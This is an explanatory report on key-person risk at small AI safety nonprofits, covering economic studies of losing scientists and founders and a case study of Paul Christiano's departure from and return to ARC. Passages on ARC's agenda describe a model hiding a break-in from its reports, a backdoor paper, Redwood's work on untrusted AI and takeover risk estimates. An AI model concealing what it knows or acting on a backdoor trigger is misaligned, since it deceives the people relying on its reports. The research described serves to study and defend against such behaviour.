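# Leadership changes and founder departures at small AI safety nonprofits

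## How a small research nonprofit comes to depend on one person

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. Companies, universities and governments do much of this research, and several dozen nonprofits do the rest. Most of these nonprofits have fewer than thirty staff, and many grew up around a single researcher who chose the problems, attracted colleagues and won over donors. A key person is someone whose departure would stop or seriously damage an organization's main work. Key-person dependence is the degree to which research, funding, hiring and authority depend on that person.

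Most of the known cases come from five organizations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked for most of its history on the mathematics of safe AI and has since shifted toward policy and warning the public. Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. METR, which began as a team inside ARC, measures what AI systems can do. Redwood Research looks for ways to use AI systems safely even when those systems can't be trusted, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) works to prevent futures with extreme suffering.

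### Legal form, board and donors

Most such groups are US charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and nobody owns the organization. A board of directors has legal control and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who is usually called the executive director.

ARC lists five full-time researchers, one operations employee and a board of three. Christiano is one of the researchers, the executive director and a board member, so he holds one of the three votes over his own job. ARC's other two directors are not on its staff. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) warns in its *Governance Practices* that very small boards may lack the skills to govern, and advises that employees should not dominate a board of any size. MIRI is larger, with 28 people working for it at some point in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*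 (2025), the yearly public filing known as Form 990.

These organizations sell almost nothing. Contributions made up 99.7% of the $13.6 million METR took in during 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page. Much of the field's money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In the early years, it mostly backed training programs and young research centers and gave them wide freedom to explore, as described in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025). Grants on those terms let the grantee's leader decide how to use the money, so the donor is in effect relying on that leader's judgment.

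### Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit

Researchers still start organizations this way, now with far more money. In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would leave for family reasons and return to the San Francisco Bay Area. He planned to start "a new nonprofit alignment research org" while remaining an adviser to AISI, and he invited experienced research directors to replace him. The nonprofit launched in June under the name Sequent and later became Resolution. Coefficient Giving then approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, for what it described as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving". The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, and Coefficient Giving is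 the only funder to start with.

Resolution only partly fits the pattern. It has seven founders: Irving, two colleagues from AISI and four people from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. It aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years. A handful of research directors will have wide autonomy over direction, culture and hiring, and all will report to Irving. In its launch post, Resolution attributes the success of small alignment teams to research focus, opinionated leadership, distinct cultures and low coordination costs. If that is right, dependence on a strong founder comes partly from the same qualities that make a small group productive, and having several semi-independent directors would spread the risk but not remove it. Starting Resolution also took senior people out of AISI and Timaeus.

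### Five things a founder supplies

When a founder leaves, a nonprofit can lose some of what they brought much faster than the rest. The speeds below are inferences from how research, hiring and grants work, not measurements.

A research agenda is the set of problems an organization works on and its reasons for expecting progress on them. When its author leaves, current projects tend to carry on for some months because the staff know the next steps. Revision stops much sooner, because few people have the standing to declare that a line of work has failed and choose another. Researchers also take agendas with them when they leave. MIRI long had a team on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how reasoning systems form beliefs and make decisions. As MIRI turned toward policy, its leaders considered setting the team up as an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella,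 but MIRI (2024) reported in its June newsletter that "parting ways made the most sense". In 2026, Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that a five-person group would continue research in the same spirit. Two of its members, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, had been on MIRI's payroll in 2024.

Tacit knowledge is know-how and judgment that nobody has written down, such as a researcher's sense of which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running. Resolution's founders hold that people acquire it through long experience and intensive mentorship. If they are right, a departing founder cannot pass it on in a memo. The organization loses that knowledge when the founder leaves, but outsiders may not notice for a year because papers already under way still appear. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentorship.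 Its new researchers will arrive with judgment of their own, but it gives up the usual way of training a successor.

Funders can come to trust a person before there is any organization to assess. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help him set up an institute. Its stated policy is to fund generously "when we believe in a team". Funders and founders often know each other already. Luke Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, was MIRI's executive director until 2015, according to filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page. Established groups can also point to results. Coefficient Giving cited the research agendas Redwood had pioneered when it explained its recommendation of more than $70 million for the group. A founder's exit seldom cuts off money at once,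 because grants run for a fixed term, two years in Redwood's case. The danger comes at renewal, and reserves can delay it further. At the end of 2024, MIRI had net assets of $15.2 million, enough to cover more than two years of spending at $6.5 million a year.

A departure affects recruitment faster. A candidate who applied to work with a particular scientist can withdraw within days, and colleagues who came for the same reason may start looking for other jobs within months. Resolution wrote in its launch post that it expects to attract leading theorists partly because Irving and Daniel Murfet, formerly head of research at Timaeus, have "strong reputations". Of its $160 million grant, $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs, so part of the grant could be at risk if Irving left early and recruitment faltered.

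A board can quickly transfer a founder's formal authority to a successor, but it can't transfer the founder's informal authority. Staff may keep treating the founder's view as decisive, whoever holds the title. Outside the organization, governments and companies listen to individuals. Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and in 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit arm of the company that makes ChatGPT. He holds both positions personally, so ARC may gain standing from them while he runs it but would have no claim to either if he left.

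### Founder, chief executive and leading researcher

Founder, chief executive and leading researcher are separate roles, though people often speak of "the head" of such an organization as if they were one job. One person holds all three at ARC today, while three people have held them at MIRI. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a co-founder and the most prominent researcher, Nate Soares was executive director for years, and Malo Bourgon, previously chief operating officer, became chief executive in 2023. MIRI explained that it gave Bourgon the title of CEO because it reserves "director" for board members, and he was not one. Pay is also a poor guide to rank. In 2024 Yudkowsky, as board chair and head researcher, earned $599,970 and Bourgon earned $241,531.

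Irving's position is easy to misread in the same way. The research directors at Resolution report to him, but 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed him, introduced him as Resolution's "cofounder and chief scientist", which is not a chief executive's title.

People in these roles hold different shares of the five assets. A later chief executive who leaves may take little of the agenda, and the board can choose a replacement from a fairly wide field of managers. A leading researcher with no executive post can leave with the agenda and the unwritten judgment without any change to the names listed on the tax return.

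### Ways of leaving

Some founders take another job and give up every role, but many change position inside the organization, as Soares did when he became MIRI's president. The organization need not lose anything in that case, but staff may be unsure whose decision counts. Others move to the board. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood, was its chief executive for two years and then chaired its board while running Constellation, an AI safety research center, according to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* page. When a founder sits on the board, the organization can still draw on their legal authority and the donors' confidence in them, and the founder also becomes one of the successor's supervisors.

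Leaving with a team does more damage to the parent organization than leaving alone, because the agenda, tacit knowledge and staff all go at once. If the team becomes a separate legal entity by agreement, this is a spin-out, and the parent may have wanted it. Death allows no handover (the period in which one leader passes duties and authority to the next) unless somebody prepared for it. Some founders come back, as Christiano did at ARC, so what looked like a succession turns out to have been temporary. These kinds of departure can overlap. Irving, for example, left AISI with two colleagues and still advises it.

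### Five tests, and the evidence for them

Whether an organization weathered such a change is partly a matter of judgment, but five questions make the judgment easier to check.

| Test | Question | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Did it keep working on the same problem? | Strategy posts; the entry on changed programs in its tax return |
| Staff | Did the researchers stay? | Current and archived staff pages; employee totals |
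| Output | Did research keep its pace and quality? | Papers, software, technical posts |
| Funding | Did donors renew their support? | Tax returns; funders' grant announcements |
| Successor | Did the new leader last? | Staff pages; officers named in tax returns |

An organization can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the departure. Contributions to MIRI fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022, the year before Bourgon took over, and were $0.6 million in 2024. Comparing only 2021 with 2024 could make the handover look like the cause. A mission can also change because the old and new leaders agree that it should.

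Tax returns are the only part of this record that organizations must produce in a standard format, and they arrive late. MIRI signed its 2024 return on 7 November 2025, so a departure in January 2024 would have appeared there about 22 months later. Groups with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter form, and those with under $50,000 in revenue need only send the IRS an electronic postcard.

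The details in the returns can also mislead. Returns list only officers and the best-paid employees. Duncan Sabien is on MIRI's list for 2022 and 2024 but not 2023; he may have been away that year, or others may have earned more. METR's 2024 return lists two people with "CEO" in their titles but doesn't show when each held the post. MIRI's returns list Soares as president from 2021, but by MIRI's own account he took up that role only in the 2023 reorganization, so anyone relying on the returns would date the change two years too early. Organizations do have a common standard for counting independent directors, which the IRS sets out in its *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*.

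Almost everything else comes from the organizations themselves, on their own schedule. MIRI tried out its new chief executive from February 2023, made the change official in June, and admitted when it later told the public that the news was "somewhat overdue". Staff pages list only current roles, so ARC's gives no sign that Christiano was ever away. Reasons for leaving are even harder to check. The only evidence for Irving's family reasons is his own statement, which is normal and no ground for suspicion, but a founder whom the board had pushed out might well publish a similar one. Organizations that keep their research private leave few papers to count, and people who settle a dispute quietly have little reason to write about it afterwards. The absence of a public quarrel is therefore weak evidence that a handover went well.

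## What studies of lost scientists and founders measured

Economists have measured what happens to a group after it loses its central person, mostly in universities and private companies. People usually choose when to leave, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their departure, and the same problem arises when comparing a nonprofit's record before and after its founder left. A founder may leave because money is running short or the research has stalled, in which case the decline that follows would have come anyway. Another may wait until the organization is thriving and a good successor is ready, so that growth hides a real loss. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in research partnerships, where comparing the periods before and after partners choose to separate mixes up what the partnership contributed with the reasons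 it ended.

Sudden deaths largely avoid the problem, because their timing has little to do with how the work was going. Dismissals for ancestry or politics are useful for the same reason. Researchers then compare the people left behind with similar people who lost nobody, usually by a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change among those who lost someone) − (change in the comparison group)

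Suppose the coauthors of a dead scientist went from 10 papers a year to 9, while similar scientists went from 10 to 9.8. The estimated effect of the death is the difference between the two declines, a loss of 0.8 papers a year, or about 8%. A before-and-after comparison of the coauthors alone would give a loss of 1 paper. The method assumes that the output of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the death. Researchers check this by comparing the groups' trends in the years before it.

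### Coauthors of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research. It traced 5,267 of their coauthors at US medical schools and matched nearly all of them, by career length, publication record and history of collaboration, to coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. After the death, the coauthors' output, with papers in highly cited journals given more weight, fell by about 8% relative to that of their matches. Excluding papers written with the dead scientist, it fell by about 5%. The gap widened over time, became statistically significant after three or four years, and never closed. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors could work through the dead scientist's last ideas for a while, and that many felt the absence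 only when they next applied for a grant, typically after three to five years.

The evidence suggests that eminent scientists help colleagues more by supplying ideas than by helping them get funding. Coauthors' output fell no further when the dead scientist had ties to federal grant panels or had been especially well funded. It did fall further when the scientist had been heavily cited, though that difference was only weakly significant. Coauthors in the top quarter for overlap in research topics lost roughly 11% of their output on top of the 6.5% that other coauthors lost. The effect shrank with coauthors' experience, and those more than 25 years past their degrees showed no clear loss. The dead scientist's influence over journal editors could still explain part of the result, a possibility noted in the study.

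Si and Wang studied which coauthors lose most when a scientist dies. They used 63 unexpected deaths between 1995 and 2008 and 9,263 pairs of a dead scientist and a coauthor, with publications up to 2013. They inferred how similar two people's expertise was from the journals each published in and the literature those journals cite. Among the 40% of coauthors closest in expertise, output weighted by journal quality fell by 18.3% relative to coauthors at a middle distance, and the gap persisted. Among the most distant 15%, the number of papers fell by 13.5% relative to the middle group, perhaps because they had relied on a specialist skill that they couldn't easily replace. This second result is less certain, since a formal test could not rule out that the loss changes in only one direction with distance. The main estimates compare bereaved coauthors with one another, so they don't measure how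 much the average coauthor lost.

### Coauthors and local colleagues

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. By the end of 1934 it had removed 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians. Waldinger followed these three fields at all 33 universities from 1925 to 1938 in *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), a working paper for a study published in a journal in 2012. Some departments lost more than half their staff and others lost nobody, which made it possible to compare them.

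Waldinger found no harm to the output of colleagues who stayed in the affected departments, even when they shared a specialization with the people dismissed. But losing a coauthor of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, wherever the scientist worked. (Mathematicians wrote together too rarely for an estimate.) Only those who had published with the dismissed scientist within the previous four years became less productive. The data end in 1938, so they can't show whether the damage lasted more than five years.

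The American results only partly agree with this. Azoulay and colleagues found that coauthors at the dead scientist's own institution fared no worse than coauthors elsewhere, but their sample contained no local colleagues who were not coauthors. Their estimate also combines the effect of losing the scientist's ideas with the effect of anything the university did to compensate, such as giving the survivors more support. The results differ more sharply on old partnerships. In Germany, losing a former collaborator did not reduce a scientist's output if the collaboration had already lapsed. In the American sample, the average pair had last published together nine years before the death, yet the survivors' output still fell, and it did not fall significantly more for recent partners. One possible reason is that a leading life scientist supplied ideas to a whole line of research, and former partners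 used them without writing joint papers. The two studies also differ in period, subject and the kind of shock, any of which could explain the difference.

Waldinger's finding about local colleagues covers only the individual output of established scientists who stayed. The quality of the universities as a whole did fall, because the government had expelled many of their best people. The losses also affected students more than professors. According to a summary of Waldinger's research by Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science citation database, doctoral students in depleted departments did worse on measures that included publishing a dissertation in a top journal and finding employment.

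In a nonprofit with ten researchers, nearly everyone is both a local colleague and a close collaborator. Staff work on the founder's topic, often write with the founder, and tend to be early in their careers. These conditions suggest that the larger estimates for coauthors are a better guide than the reassuring result for German departments.

### What outsiders do afterwards

A dominant scientist's death can also open up a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, about half after a long illness and 41% suddenly. They compared those subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists lived, using data that covered at least three years after each death. The dead scientist's collaborators published fewer articles, while people who had never worked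 with the scientist published markedly more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Most came from other fields and were not existing rivals of the scientist.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away while a leading scientist was alive because they didn't want to challenge that person. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that these scientists had used control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. But former collaborators could still hold newcomers back after the death. Fewer outsiders entered where the collaborators were close-knit or had power over funding and publication, or where the field relied on a narrow set of techniques.

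These gains went to the field and came from people outside the scientist's circle, so they don't show that an organization benefits when a dominant founder leaves. A nonprofit's remaining staff correspond to the scientist's collaborators, whose output fell. An organization might capture some of the benefit by hiring a new research lead from elsewhere and letting that person change direction, though the study didn't test this. Even the benefit to the field is doubtful when a founder only changes jobs, because a prominent researcher who is still publishing may continue to deter challengers. The paper includes a warning against applying its results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Theoretical work on AI alignment may be closer to mathematics than to biomedicine in this way.

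### Founders of young companies

A scientist who loses a coauthor usually keeps their job and often has a separate grant. More than half of the American coauthors had led at least one major federal grant. Employees of a small company can lose their employer.

*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) examined the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs in Norway and found large, lasting damage to growth and profits. Small startups tended to close. Larger ones more often survived but shrank, with sales about 60% lower on average. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the sample came from 73,000 firms founded between 1999 and 2015, and anyone who had owned at least 10% at the start counted as an entrepreneur. An earlier draft, *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), followed 205 firms whose majority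 owner had died and matched each to a similar firm founded in the same year. Becker and Hvide had expected a dip and then a rebound, but saw no recovery after four or five years.

The results on size and age are less settled. In the draft, the damage was weaker in firms more than seven years old, and there was no effect in the largest fifth of firms, those with more than eight employees. Most AI safety nonprofits would fall in that group. Becker and Hvide cautioned that these firms differed so much from one another that the test could have missed an effect. The final study, which covered about seven times as many deaths, found heavy losses among larger startups and a serious setback in firms more than eight years old. The draft is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit with twenty staff would be unharmed by losing its founder.

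Part of the damage might come from any sudden change of leader. To separate this effect from the loss of a founder, Becker and Hvide compared the unexpected deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the unexpected deaths of those who had not. The founders' firms did much worse. The damage was also smaller when the founder had supplied money without working in the business. Becker and Hvide conclude that founders contribute something a successor can't readily replace. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because firms that had already hired an outside chief executive may have had better routines and more managers ready to step in.

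Young organizations struggle to replace early employees as well as founders. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, used US tax and employment records to identify about 25,000 startups in which a member of the original team died by the age of 60, within six years of the firm's start. They matched each to a near-identical firm that had no such death. Five years after losing a founder, a firm was 24% more likely to have closed, and nearly all of that difference arose in the first year after the death. Losing a non-founder who had joined in the firm's first year cut employment and revenue by about 6%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Firms that lost someone who had joined in the second year recovered within two or three years.

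Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to norms, routines and tacit knowledge that form in the first year and stay with the people who created them. They mostly defined founders as the three best-paid people present from the first quarter, so some of these "founders" were probably senior employees. Even so, the finding suggests that when a nonprofit's founder leaves and its first hires follow, their departures may do lasting damage of their own. The first hires also mattered more, relative to founders, in smaller teams.

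### Applying the numbers to a small nonprofit

None of these studies followed charities, so any figure for a nonprofit is an extrapolation. If a group of ten researchers loses its founder and the other nine each become 8% less productive, the group loses roughly 0.7 of a researcher's output in addition to the founder's own. With the combined loss of nearly 17% for American coauthors with the closest topics, the figure is about 1.5. On these numbers, the group could survive the reduced output of its remaining staff. Closure, failed hiring or the loss of a major donor would do more harm, but the studies of scientists didn't measure those risks because the coauthors mostly worked elsewhere and had their own support.

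The company studies do measure the risk of closure, but a nonprofit runs out of money differently. A small business can lose customers within weeks of a founder's death, and its ownership may pass to heirs who don't want to run it. Nobody inherits a nonprofit, and its fixed-term grants may outlast the first year, when most of the extra closures among American startups occurred. But a nonprofit with one main funder may close if that funder refuses a grant, whereas a company with hundreds of customers can survive losing several.

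The largest difference from the deaths studied is that most departing founders are still alive and can explain old decisions, finish joint papers, advise the successor and reassure donors. A planned exit also leaves time for a handover. These advantages should make the damage smaller than after a death. But a living founder can also recruit former staff, start a rival group or persuade donors to move their money, so the harm from an ordinary departure could exceed the estimates from deaths.

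Contact doesn't always continue after a departure, even when it is possible. Onozuka (2012) points out in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of Waldinger's study, that most of the scholars dismissed in Germany emigrated and their joint research with those who stayed almost stopped. German scientists of the period constantly wrote letters to each other, so distance alone was probably not the reason. Persecution makes this an extreme case, and a founder who moves across town on good terms is far more likely to keep collaborating. However, the German losses fell on people with recent joint projects, which suggests that continuing those projects after a departure would preserve more than occasional advice would.

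Effects of the size found among scientists could easily go unnoticed in a single organization's record. For a group that publishes ten papers a year, an 8% fall is less than one paper, which is well within normal variation. Among the American coauthors, the loss took three or four years to become clear, even with thousands of people in the sample. Closures, staff departures and abandoned research agendas are easier to detect in one organization than a change in its number of papers, but their causes are just as hard to establish.

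## Paul Christiano's departure from the Alignment Research Center and return

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, joined the US government in April 2024 and had announced his return as executive director by early August 2026. Jacob Hilton led ARC for about two years in between. ARC continued to pursue its mission but changed its approach, and people who worked there describe the change as an improvement. Christiano still contributed to ARC's research while Hilton was in charge, so the case provides only limited evidence about the effects of losing a founder.

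### The founder's agenda

Christiano (2021) wrote in *Announcing the alignment research center* that he was working on ARC full-time. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he had just spent four years at OpenAI, where he led alignment research and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. At ARC he led the theory team, which was separate from the team that became METR. In 2023 the theory team had only two other permanent members, Mark Xu and Hilton, according to the recruitment post *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*.

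The theory team wanted to train AI systems to report honestly the information they contain. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict what its security cameras will show. If a burglar tampers with a camera, the model may correctly predict normal-looking footage even though its internal calculations reflect the break-in. ARC wanted a training method that would make the model report the break-in. The example comes from *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account by a researcher with a background in statistical physics who spent two weeks at ARC in December 2025. The researcher had found the original idea sensible as philosophy but had struggled to turn it into experiments on real models.

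ARC's proposed solution depends on mechanistic explanations, which use a neural network's internal calculations to explain why it behaves as it does. Most researchers who study neural networks' internals want explanations that a person can follow. ARC expects its explanations to be too complex for that, perhaps as large as the network itself, and wants an algorithm that can use them to predict the network's behavior. Developers could then estimate how a model would act in situations absent from training, and train it to act better in them.

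Christiano explains the thinking behind this in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Mathematicians and physicists who find a surprising regularity nearly always explain it eventually. Nobody can yet do the same for a large AI model. Researchers can find out how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of math problem only by giving it the problems and counting. Christiano thinks this ignorance is at the root of the alignment problem, because people who don't know why a model works can't tell when it will stop working.

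An agenda like this is hard for someone else to take over, partly because its central term, "mechanistic," has no definition. ARC's researchers use the rule of thumb that a mechanistic method must not rely on unchecked cases resembling checked ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, which allows about a million combinations, and outputs 1 on each of 100 combinations chosen at random. Ordinary sampling would give an estimated average output of 1. If a rough analysis of the network's structure had suggested an average of 0, a mechanistic method would raise that estimate only to about 0.0001. The 100 known cases would count, but the estimate for the rest would stay at 0 until someone supplied a reason why the network always outputs 1.

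Eric Neyman, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledged in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the concept was informal, but wrote that the staff had strong enough opinions about it to guide their work. Newcomers probably acquire such tacit knowledge mainly by working with people who already have it. Neyman also wrote that ARC had previously had no particular benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough. Without one, the decision depends heavily on whoever has the standing to make it, who in a team of three was presumably Christiano.

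### The government post and the hiring pause

On 16 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano lists himself on his website as a former technical lead of both.

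Hilton already knew the agenda, having been on the theory team for at least a year. Before that, he had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. His doctorate is in set theory, a branch of pure mathematics. The *Jacob Hilton* page of MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists him as both a researcher and the executive director of ARC. Like Christiano, he led the organization while doing research. It is unclear exactly when he took over.

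In January 2024, three months before the government announcement, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) added a note to its recruitment post that it had paused hiring and expected to resume in the second half of the year. The pause is poor evidence that Christiano's departure disrupted recruitment. ARC gave no reason for it, the AI Safety Institute didn't announce even its own director until February, and a team of three can run out of time to train people for many other reasons. A connection is still plausible, because a leader who expects to leave might put off new hires, especially in a team where newcomers need close supervision.

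The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was advertising for researchers again in 2025. It now takes visiting researchers all year round, usually for ten weeks, and most of its team members started that way. During a visit, both sides can see whether the arrangement suits them, and the visitors have time to pick up some of the judgment that nobody has written down.

### A more concrete goal

ARC kept publishing under Hilton. ARC posts under his name include a paper on backdoors, hidden flaws that make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears, and an overview of how ARC's projects fit together. He also drew attention to a series by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the obstacles facing ARC's research agenda.

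The bigger change came in 2025, when ARC set itself the goal of estimating a network's behavior more efficiently than random sampling. Sampling means running the network on many randomly chosen inputs and averaging the results. It works well for common behavior and very badly for rare disasters, as an example in Neyman's post shows. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three things go wrong at once, each of them happens on one input in a million, and they are independent of one another. The chance of a catastrophe is then

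1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1 in 10¹⁸

Someone who only ran the model would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to see one catastrophe. If they had learned from the model's structure that the catastrophe has three independent parts, they could measure each part with about a million runs, or about 3 million in total, and multiply the results. Finding structure of that kind in a real model is the difficult part of ARC's plan.

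Neyman calls the general version of this goal the matching sampling principle. If someone averages a network's output over N random runs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC wants a mechanistic method that takes no longer than those N runs and achieves

average squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

A short explanation of the network's structure would guide the method. ARC averages the error over many questions about the same network, since an explanation could otherwise contain the answer to a single question. ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks have no structure to exploit. Trained networks have a lot of structure, and Neyman expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do far better on them.

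The new goal also made ARC less dependent on one person's judgment, because anyone with the right skills can now compare a proposed method with sampling and see which is more accurate for the same computing time. The work also became easier to divide. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), researcher Mike Winer described it as well suited to "parcelling out to academics", each of whom could take on a type of network or problem they already understood. The visitor in December 2025 received small research problems suited to a physicist, and thought ARC ran much like a university computer science lab, with individual projects and regular meetings to deal with bottlenecks. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve on some of its algorithms.

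### How much progress ARC made

Neyman wrote that in 2025 ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. Christiano led ARC for the first two years of that period, so by this account ARC progressed faster after he left. But this is an insider's judgment, since MATS's *Eric Neyman* page lists him as an ARC researcher and his post invited readers to apply for jobs. The results he described also weren't yet ready for publication, and he may have known less about ARC's work when he was an intern.

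Later publications support part of what he wrote. ARC's new methods were competitive with sampling on several problems about random mathematical objects, such as estimating how often a random set of logical conditions holds. ARC then moved on to random neural networks, whose internal settings are random instead of trained. Its algorithm starts with summary statistics of the inputs, such as their averages and correlations, and uses them to estimate the same statistics for each layer in turn until it reaches the output. Keeping more statistics makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer. In June 2026 Winer called this algorithm one of the "crown jewels" of the approach and reported that it ran more efficiently than sampling.

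ARC had made much less progress on trained networks, which are what matter for safety. Neyman reported substantial progress on one narrow case, a two-layer network in which only the second layer had been trained. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves finding and using structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". After his return, Christiano told a reader that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks. He said that explaining the models in AlgZoo, ARC's collection of very small trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has 432 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), according to another reader, while leading AI models have trillions.

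ARC also gave less attention to questions that its new benchmark didn't cover. Winer thought the most neglected was what an AI system should be aligned to. Useful work on that question requires a strong grasp of ARC's methods and decent knowledge of the wider alignment field, and few people have both. Christiano has both, so his absence may have contributed to the neglect, though Winer didn't suggest this.

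### Christiano's involvement while he was away

In 2026, before Christiano returned, ARC published a research post describing joint work by Wilson Wu, George Robinson, Winer, Victor Lecomte and Christiano. The list of names doesn't show who did what, so Christiano may have supplied a central idea or only joined some discussions. It is also unclear who first proposed the 2025 change of goal. ARC's team therefore built its record under Hilton while its founder, who had given up the top job, was still available to at least some of his former colleagues.

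A reader commenting on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) recalled that he had largely stopped posting around the time he entered government, both on the discussion forum LessWrong and in the internal chat at Constellation, the shared office where ARC is based. If this one reader's impression is right, outsiders lost touch with his thinking while ARC's researchers did not.

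Because Christiano stayed involved with ARC, his departure is a poor match for the studies of scientists who died, whose coauthors lost them completely. He was also away for only a little over two years. The losses among the American coauthors took three or four years to become clear, so even a complete break might not have shown its full effect by the time he returned.

### The return

Christiano's stated reasons for returning had more to do with AI safety as a whole than with problems at ARC. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Most current research tries to influence how models generalize from their training, prevent them from doing harm, or detect when they are misaligned, and Christiano thinks all of these approaches could fail at around the same time. People would then probably have months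 or years to find another approach, during an emergency and with AI assistants whose conceptual work they might not be able to trust. He wants to do some of that thinking in advance, and regards ARC's agenda as the most promising single backup plan.

The plan depends on two assumptions. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going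 to fail, he thinks there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

These are the personal estimates of someone recruiting for his own organization, and some readers were much less hopeful. One objected that whether an action is aligned depends on what people meant and on the circumstances, which no analysis of a network's calculations can supply. Another asked how ARC would make sure that its explanations tracked what people cared about. Christiano replied that ARC might, for example, define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain observations. He had some thoughts about why that should work, but they were "far from a complete story".

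That reply is the closest thing to direct public evidence that some knowledge stayed with the founder. Weeks earlier, Winer had written about a closely related problem, how to tell whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. He said he couldn't begin to articulate how a solution would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Christiano has written about these ideas before and admits that he hasn't solved the problem.

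Christiano returned to run ARC's research and wrote that its agenda would be his main focus for the next six months. Hilton stayed as vice president of research. ARC began looking for a chief of staff to handle everything except research direction. The job included recruitment, communications, fundraising and project management, and Christiano described many of these as tasks that would otherwise fall to him. He also wanted an automation lead to build tools so that AI could do more of ARC's technical work. He expected rapid growth within months.

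Christiano's return to ARC is in one sense part-time, because he still advises the government at CAISI one day a week, and he wrote that he might do more advising again in the future. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He sits on its safety and security committee and attends the board of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his government role excludes all OpenAI matters and all evaluations of AI models. He was still head of ARC in mid-November, when Patel (2026) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano*. He told Patel that superintelligence had about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers didn't slow down. If it does arrive that soon, the 6 to 12 months that ARC may need to test its approach could be most of the time it has.

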